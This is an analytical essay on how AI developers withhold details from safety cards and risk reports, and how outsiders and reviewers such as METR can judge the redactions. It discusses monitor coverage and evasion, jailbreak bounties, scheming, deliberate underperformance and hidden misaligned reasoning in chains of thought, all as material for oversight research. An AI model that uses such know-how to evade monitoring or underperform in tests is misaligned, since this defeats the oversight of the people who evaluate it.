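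A final reason to withhold details is that a developer can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are public. This is a strong argument for delay but a weaker one for permanent secrecy, and it does not address the needs of people who have to decide today whether to rely on the system. Those people also cannot tell whether a detail was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing if the developer uses the same label for both.

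### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long rejected secrecy about design. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A modern key may be a random string of 128 bits, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and knowing how the cipher works does not help an attacker guess the right one. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it quickly. The design is much harder to replace, so the cipher's security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Publishing the design also allows other experts to look for mistakes.

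AI classifiers have no such key. A classifier learns from examples, and it will always get some cases wrong. Its weights are secret and impossible to guess, but they are a poor substitute for a key. Training a new classifier takes much longer than changing a key, and a new one trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes. An attacker also learns something from each refusal about the boundary between what the classifier allows and blocks, whereas normal use of a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key.

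Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a poor argument for publishing everything about a classifier, but it is still useful as a standard for testing one. A developer can explain the design to outside testers in confidence and then publish how well the safeguard held up. If the safeguard fails only when testers know the design, its protection depends on secrecy, and the public can learn this without learning the design. Anthropic's bug bounty partly follows this approach. On average, more than 100 people a month work under a confidentiality agreement to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and they can earn up to $45,000 per jailbreak. However, the public description omits how much these testers know about the classifiers.

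The principle applies much better to the controls that protect model weights. Passwords, hardware keys and access permissions are replaceable secrets, and a well-designed control should work even if a thief knows it exists, which may be why Anthropic can list ten of these controls.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Kerckhoffs's principle seems to contradict the military rule that "loose lips sink ships". Swire tried to reconcile the two in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

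| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, disclosure improves security because attackers learn little while defenders find and fix mistakes. In the military case, it mainly helps the enemy. In the information-sharing case, attackers and defenders both gain a lot, so whether it improves security depends on which effect is larger and on whether the defenders can talk among themselves.

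The value of secrecy also depends on how easily attackers can discover the secret through trial and error. A hidden trap works well against the first attack on a military base, but hackers can attack a firewall or a popular program repeatedly and learn from each attempt. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a response from Princeton's technology policy centre, restates the point that secrecy helps little when probing is easy and makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless. Swire's model includes a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. He thinks secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes.

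For a public chatbot's classifiers, this part of the model supports openness. Anyone with an account can try many requests and see which ones the system blocks, so the general outline of what it blocks will not stay secret for long. But the developer can notice a user who keeps testing the limits and close the account, while someone who reads the same information in a safety card leaves no trace. Secrecy about classifiers therefore delays attackers and gives the developer a chance to spot them, but it does not provide lasting protection.

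Monitoring of internal agents is closer to surveillance. An agent or employee who breaks a rule and hears nothing can't tell whether the monitor missed it or a reviewer hasn't reached the case yet. They learn little from each attempt and risk discovery, so a published description of what is monitored would reveal far more than probing could. Of the seven kinds of detail, this is probably the one for which Swire's model most clearly supports secrecy.

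Swire also concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when many independent users could act on the information, there is no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no central authority can put defences in place. OpenAI's image classifier fits this description fairly well, because different platforms use it and each has to set its own threshold. Anthropic's classifiers do not, because Anthropic runs them itself and can change them for everyone, so users would have no fix to install if it published a flaw. Publishing the flaw might help other developers with similar classifiers, but Anthropic could tell those developers privately.

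Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against copying the norms of software security. They accept that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but argue against assuming the same of AI research. The effect of disclosure depends largely on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would discover the knowledge anyway. For example, a software company can often patch a bug, but no patch can remove the danger of a method for making a pathogen.

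Neither axis of the table in Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* measures whether disclosure helps outsiders judge a safety claim. A detail that doesn't help anyone repair a safeguard may still be essential for deciding whether to trust it. Swire acknowledges that a software developer often has to reveal a great deal about its code before other system owners will trust it, whereas nobody expects a military base to reveal its booby traps. A company that asks hospitals and governments to rely on its model has defenses to hide and also needs to earn their trust.

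### Details needed to attack and to judge

An attacker usually needs particulars, such as the exact prompt, the unmonitored system or the setting that turns a control off. Someone judging a safety claim often needs only quantities and results, such as how many attempts and failures there were, how serious the failures were, how long they went unfixed and who checked. Developers should generally publish the quantities and results and withhold the particulars. By this rule, Anthropic was right to disclose that its monitoring has gaps and to withhold how to exploit them, but it could also have published the average time it took to fix jailbreaks. That figure would help readers judge the safeguards much more than it would help an attacker.

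Withholding details is a problem when the conclusion depends on them. If a monitor covers half of all agent activity, the other half could be harmless experiments or agents with access to model weights. Readers need to know which, but that information would also help someone evade the monitor. Sometimes a broader statement is enough, such as that no unmonitored agent can access the weights. But the developer can say this only if it is true, so leaving it out may suggest that some unmonitored agents do have access.

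Another example is what the new classifiers on Fable 5.2 now let through. Similarly, a biologist may be unable to judge whether a weapons test covers the hardest steps without seeing questions that nobody should publish.

When a weakness can be fixed, developers can wait to disclose it until the details no longer help attackers. The gap that The Next Web described had ended in April 2026, so attackers could no longer use it when Anthropic disclosed it in August, but readers could still learn from it. Waiting does not make a hazardous biology question safe to publish, however, and it helps little when each new classifier closely resembles the last. In those cases, the public has to depend on someone who can read the full text.

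## What outsiders can conclude from the published text alone

Most people who rely on a safety card will never see what the developer removed from it, so they have to decide how to interpret the gaps. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually using the example of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer.

### When silence means bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can report or conceal each one but cannot lie, perhaps because customers can check what he says. Milgrom shows that if reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer will assume that any missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument, also published in 1981.

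Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain the logic with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, and students above that level want to reveal theirs too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain from disclosure.

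Milgrom's result that buyers should assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds doesn't carry over to every redaction in a safety card, because it depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and no reader of a safety card can do that. Marked redactions help because they at least show that something is missing.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported. Someone who has time only for the summary of a 319-page card is in a similar position, and would be prudent to assume that the results outside the summary are no better than the weakest one in it.

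### When silence has an innocent explanation

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. In Smith's version of the model, people disclose only if their news is better than some threshold T, which satisfies

T − c = the average of everyone below T,

where c is the cost of disclosure. If revealing grades costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, the threshold is 2.6. Students below it stay silent and average 2.3, which is also what a student with exactly 2.6 would have left after paying the cost. Employers still think less of silent students, but they no longer assume the worst.

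One downside for an AI developer of disclosing details about its safeguards is that they would help attackers. Smith mentions a common criticism of the disclosure model, that it assumes the downsides of disclosure are the same for everyone. That assumption is probably wrong for safeguards too. A full account of a weak safeguard is likely to help attackers more than a full account of a strong one, so developers with the weakest safeguards may also have the best honest reason to withhold the details.

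In 1985, Ronald Dye found another way unravelling can fail. In his model, some people have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose that one student in five has no transcript, and employers cannot tell which silent students these are. By Smith's formula, employers will value a silent student at about 2.62, so every student with a lower average, such as a 2.1, will keep quiet and be valued at 2.62 too. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive, so buyers may believe that a seller who is hiding a bad result has no conclusive result to report.

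Smith adds that Dye's model also fits people who have information but cannot credibly convey it. A developer whose strong evidence is unsafe to publish is in this position, and to outsiders it looks the same as a developer whose evidence is weak. Because some redactions are genuinely needed for security, redactions made for other reasons can pass as security redactions too.

US company filings provide some evidence that permission to withhold sensitive details can be misused. Companies have to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which allows them to redact information that is not material to investors and would harm them competitively if published. Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, conclude that managers also use these redactions to hide bad news. Since April 2019, companies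 have been able to redact contracts without the SEC's prior approval. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies redacted more often after the change and that insider trading became more pronounced. They infer that at least some of the redacted information mattered to investors.

These studies describe tendencies across many companies, so they cannot show which particular redactions hide bad news, and they examine contracts rather than safety reports. Smith also points out that managers volunteer bad news more often than the models predict, possibly to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers have volunteered bad news too, as in Anthropic's account of its missing biological classifiers and OpenAI's published miss rates.

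### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Developers withhold detail 60% of the time when their safeguards are adequate and 90% of the time when they are not. If this developer withholds detail, the chance that its safeguards are inadequate becomes

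(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

Withheld details raise the estimated chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate only from 20% to 27%, because developers with adequate safeguards also withhold a lot. If those developers withheld details only 10% of the time, the same silence would raise the chance to 69%. Their secrecy therefore makes it harder for outsiders to detect inadequate safeguards.

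Now suppose that a reviewer with full access reports "nothing material withheld". The reviewer would say this in 95% of cases where the safeguards are adequate and 30% of cases where they are not. The second figure is above zero because a reviewer can miss something, and because the developer may not know about the problem, as Anthropic did not in February. The report lowers the chance of inadequate safeguards from 27% to

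(0.27 × 0.30) / (0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.95) ≈ 11%.

How much the report should reassure readers depends on the reviewer. The table compares the reviewer in the example with one who is less discerning and three who are less independent. A reviewer who "signs anything" gives the developer a favourable report whatever the full text contains.

| Reviewer | Favourable report if safeguards are adequate | Favourable report if they are inadequate | Chance of inadequate safeguards after the report |
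|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 95% | 30% | 11% |
| Misses twice as many problems | 95% | 60% | 19% |
| Has a one-in-four chance of signing anything | 96% | 48% | 16% |
| Has an even chance of signing anything | 97.5% | 65% | 20% |
| Always signs | 100% | 100% | 27% |

If there is an even chance that the reviewer would sign anything, the favourable report only brings the chance of inadequate safeguards back to the original 20%. A developer can also weaken a good reviewer's report by choosing whether to publish it. If it hires two reviewers like the one in the example, who judge independently, and publishes only a favourable report, the chance of inadequate safeguards is about 16% rather than 11%. If the original reviewer refused to sign and the refusal was published, the chance would rise to 84%.

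### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Readers can compare a card with a list of what a good one would contain, so they don't have to rely entirely on guesses about motive. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote such a list in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

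The standard has 28 criteria. They cover the threat behind each test, how the evaluators built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, how well the model scored, how people scored on the same questions, and what the developer concluded. They also cover elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods evaluators use to get the model's best performance. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting it completely. To earn the half point for grading a written test, for example, a developer has to state the human graders' qualifications and affiliations. For the full point, it also has to say how many graders there were and how it recruited them.

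One criterion covers what a score could show. In the standard's invented example, human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The evaluators decide in advance that a lower score from the model would be strong evidence that it lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, because answering the questions is probably easier than helping with real laboratory work. Without this explanation, a reader might treat high and low scores as equally strong evidence.

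Under the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer can withhold hazardous details and still get full credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. The standard also accepts redacted test questions. Its sample question conceals the pathogen and the method but includes the amount of missing text (about 600 words in one passage) and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. This is much more helpful to readers than a footnote saying that the developer removed "some content".

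However, the standard covers only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet it even if the tests are badly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to find the flaws. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe.

### Three model reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests separately, and then all three researchers settled the disagreements. They also invited each company's safety team to object.

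They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Of the 23, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. The table gives the main differences. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research group SecureBio, contains questions about problems in laboratory work.

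| Item | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met at least in part for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Margins of error on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

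Some gaps affect how readers understand the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model did better than the experts on three tests and matched them, within the likely margin of error, on the other three. The comparison exaggerates the model's lead in virology because the experts took a harder version of that test.

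OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so there is no reason to suspect OpenAI of choosing the easier version to hide the improvement. Still, an ordinary choice of method can mislead a reader who does not know how it affects the scores. For another test, OpenAI explained clearly that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

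Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no example. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, but they could use the number of questions to estimate the margin of error for a given score. If a model scores 60% on 33 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. With 330 questions, it would be about 5.

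Reed and colleagues could tell what was missing but not why. They suggest that developers may have withheld elicitation details because these could help attackers or competitors, or may not have thought of some items. Their sample is also small and old, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Simula's comparison of safety cards

Comparing a card with its predecessors can reveal changes that the developer does not emphasise. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

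According to Simula's summary, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that ordinary customers cannot use. OpenAI and Google have similar problems. When Simula published the summary, Anthropic had also taken both models offline worldwide to comply with a US export-control order, so the public could not rerun even the simpler tests.

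Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic placed unfavorable results quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The card reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reports weaker resistance to prompt injection and worse handling of self-harm risks. This is the selective reporting that Milgrom's model predicts when readers can absorb only a few facts, although Anthropic did publish the results. The sevenfold increase would be more informative with the underlying rates.

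The comparison also found that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. But the company had stopped disclosing some details that its earlier cards included, and someone who read only the new card would have no reason to notice the omission.

Simula also criticises a "covert safeguard" that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed in the card that it would limit the model's help with developing advanced language models, and that users would not see this happening. But a user who gets a poor answer still cannot tell whether the safeguard caused it. An outside tester measuring the model's ability at these tasks would have the same difficulty.

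### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case gives readers more to examine than a set of scores, because the developer has to explain how the evidence supports its conclusion. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company claims that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

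*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the safety case. They first read it independently to avoid influencing each other, then checked its logic, searched for counter-examples and wrote three opposing arguments. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

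The reviewers found that some central terms were unclear. The safety case does not define "severe harm", so they used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. The safety case also covers "internal deployment" but does not specify whether this means use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The model could do far more damage if staff used it to maintain Search or Android than if a small team used it for experiments.

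Barrett and colleagues also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which Google DeepMind uses to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. They found that Google DeepMind supported this premise mainly with a short analogy to human employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence about how easily someone could sabotage a company on purpose. But the CrowdStrike outage does contradict the premise as worded.

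The team judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Support for the second claim was weak partly because Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had left out a fuller analysis of the possible hazards or had never done one. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the release. They judged it by the standards for such a decision, which would be too strict if Google DeepMind had meant it only as research. Their work shows that the published argument was incomplete, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They recommend that developers who withhold evidence at least say that it exists and explain its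 role in the argument, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on it.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

Developers often measure a model against promises in a separate document, the safety framework, which sets out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. When a developer changes its framework, it may judge models by a different standard in later cards. In *Silent Revision*, a September study from the University of Oxford, Zhu (2026) measured how many of these changes readers could learn about from the developers' own announcements and changelogs.

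Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the scope of a commitment, its threshold or how strongly it bound the developer. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

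Developers had published an account of their revisions for eight of the 12 pairs. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 252 of them (64%) by that standard. They did not mention 118 of the 392 (30%) even in general terms. For the other 134, they named the commitment or its general type but did not explain what had happened to it. The remaining four pairs were from xAI, which had published no account.

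Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For example, Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI research ability by replacing "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" relative to 2020–2024 rates with a phrase that contains no number. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Developers also failed to identify a larger share of the weakenings (70%) than of the strengthenings (52%). Still, silence about a change is weak evidence that it was a weakening. In the eight pairs with an account, weakenings made up 82% of the changes that developers failed to identify, only slightly more than their 78% share of all changes to existing commitments.

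The 64% figure depends on some difficult judgements. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, with Claude models doing a first pass and later checks. Two other Claude models also judged whether developers had announced changes, but their agreement with Zhu was below the level researchers usually require, mainly because they drew the line between full and partial announcements differently. The 30% figure is less sensitive to this problem. Counting by section of a framework instead of by individual commitment reduces the 64% figure to 49%. Zhu also makes no claim about motive, since the people who write a changelog may simply describe the changes they were thinking about.

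His study has an advantage over the other analyses because he had the full text of both versions. He could therefore identify exactly what the developers had left out of their accounts, though he could not tell whether they kept the promises that remained.

### Omissions that security does not explain

Security cannot explain the gaps that Zhu found, because attackers can already read both versions of a framework and would learn nothing new from a list of the differences. Security is a better explanation for some of the gaps in the three model reports. For each of the main omissions, the table considers whether disclosure would give attackers new information.

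| Missing information | Could security explain it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous test questions | Yes | The questions could help someone build a weapon, although a redacted example could still show what the test is like |
| Full details of elicitation | Often | The prompts and tools that bring out a dangerous ability could help an attacker do the same |
| Number of questions and test runs, and margins of error | No | These numbers show how precise a result is and contain no method |
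| Human scores on a public test | No | Anyone can already find them in the publication that introduced the test |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Rarely | Anthropic already publishes thresholds for individual tests |
| Changes to a safety framework | No | Both versions are public |

When security does not explain an omission, it becomes more likely that the developer is withholding bad news, although it may have been careless. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams often contribute to a model report under intense time pressure. An oversight is less plausible if a developer omits the same number again after reviewers have asked for it, especially if its competitors publish theirs.

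A reader can also allow for a missing number without deciding why it is missing. If a card says that a safeguard passed every test but omits the number of tests, the failure rate could be as high as about 10% with 30 tests, or about 0.1% with 3,000. Until the developer publishes the number, a cautious reader should not assume the lower rate.

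## Review by outsiders who see the unredacted text

Readers who cannot see a redacted passage can still learn something about it from an outsider who has read it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, each based at least partly on material the public could not see.

### From confidential draft to published review

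Anthropic tried this kind of review with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. They released it with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR.

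METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review worked. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft and its planned redactions, so the team could compare the two versions. It also shared a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It could also ask Apollo Research, another testing organisation, what it had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

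METR then asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic calculated the growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) from one model to the next
- how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

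The question about written reasoning was especially useful. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Comparing the full and public versions of the report would not have revealed this mistake, because Anthropic had not known about it.

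### The assurance checklist

Anthropic gave its first answer about training pressure in response to an assurance checklist from METR. The checklist contained ten assumptions, and METR asked Anthropic to confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. The table paraphrases five of the ten assumptions.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Why it matters |
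|---|---|
| No training had quietly reduced the model's abilities in autonomy or AI research | A low test score might otherwise be a product of that training |
| METR knew about any surprising innovation that substantially affected the model's relevant abilities | METR might otherwise be judging a weaker system than the one staff use |
| Nobody had altered the chain of thought or trained it to win human approval | The reasoning might otherwise look more innocent than it is |
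| Nobody had seen the model perform badly on purpose at any point in training | Its test results might otherwise be too low |
| Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential | METR cannot ask about a subject it has never heard of |

The last assumption resembles the statement "I have reported everything I know" from Milgrom's model. Public readers cannot verify such a statement, but METR could try. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, and it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. Anthropic's own staff could therefore contradict a false answer.

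METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published the review, and that employee revealed no substantial inconsistencies. This was a weak check, because if one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, one interview would have only a 10% chance of finding such a person. Ten interviews would have about a 65% chance.

METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers, and it did not say which assumptions the company confirmed. Readers know what METR asked, and that METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion after receiving the answers. They also know part of one answer, because METR mentions in its criticism that training had put limited pressure on the models to hide misaligned reasoning.

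### Four tests for a redaction

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, their justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and their materiality. It used the same four tests in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small amounts of text about data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
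| Justification: do the stated reasons fit? | Yes, the text was sensitive for misuse or commercial reasons | Mostly, with reservations about two labels |
| Balance: is the trade-off reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: did the removed text matter to METR's assessment? | Yes, in two cases | Not much |

In both reports, Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred. METR's confirmation of this in October was valuable because public readers cannot detect an unmarked cut and would otherwise have to wonder what else was missing.

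The two material redactions in October concerned how much Anthropic had increased effective compute to train Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed the first to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model, and the second to judge whether the report's argument also applied to Opus 4.1. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information. The final report gave some details about Opus 4.1 and disclosed that METR had received the compute estimate. METR agreed that the rest should stay confidential.

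However, METR could not directly verify the compute estimates. It received some information about how Anthropic had produced them, and it had its own measurements of what the models could do. But it still relied partly on Anthropic for the estimates, and so did members of the public who relied on its review.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in March as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the public-safety redaction "public safety and operational security". These corrections are small, but they show that a reviewer, unlike public readers, can check whether text labelled as a security redaction was withheld for some other reason.

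METR's materiality test is worded too narrowly. It covers only redactions that are material to METR's disagreements with the developer. Read literally, this excludes hidden evidence that persuaded METR to agree, which the public has just as much reason to want to know about. METR did not apply the test so literally in October, since both material redactions supported its agreement with Anthropic.

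The four tests also cover only text that a developer writes and then removes. In March, Anthropic privately told METR things that had never been in the report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included them. A developer could therefore pass all four tests by leaving awkward information out of the first draft, unless the reviewer thought to ask about it.

### How private answers changed the findings

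METR classifies its objections by how much they affect the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates uncertainty about a supporting claim but does not overturn the conclusion, while a critical issue would probably affect it. An earlier draft of the October review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. These totals do not show how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had settled others in conversation.

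The March review is easier to follow because METR published two versions. The first covers the draft that Anthropic shared on February 11, and the second covers the revised draft of March 3. In the second version, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence, and listed them all in an appendix. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) promised another review if the public report changed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

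METR wanted better evidence about whether Anthropic's training tasks reward models for seeking power. Anthropic gave METR more information about its automated scan of the tasks and about later scans and human checks. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but a basic human review suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

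METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with safety research. The public knows that METR found the explanation satisfactory, but does not know what the explanation was.

Private information sometimes made METR more worried. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then privately told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less concerned about this skill but slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

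METR did not need confidential access to raise some of its objections. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it had surveyed thought better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the public system card, three of them had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

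METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have observed that, and it seems to have influenced METR's conclusion more than the five redacted passages did.

### Agreement without adequate evidence

A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find that the developer has not justified it. METR did this in May 2026 when it reviewed the chapter on automated research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low.

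METR agreed, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought had too few participants, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work.

METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field. It also had private material, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions the five redacted passages and the answers Anthropic provided for the March review.

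Anthropic's published argument was weak because the company had gathered too little evidence. Fewer redactions would not have fixed that, and none of the main criticisms in METR's summary was about a redaction. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would not have known the argument was weak, so a reviewer should state separately whether a conclusion is correct and whether the developer's document supports it.

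### Two reviews of the August report

METR's next two reviews both covered Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, but with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The reviewers agreed their terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for outside evaluators, which Abdullahi (2026) covers in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

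METR had far more information for its review of the chapter on automated research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered up to July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic did not believe they had.

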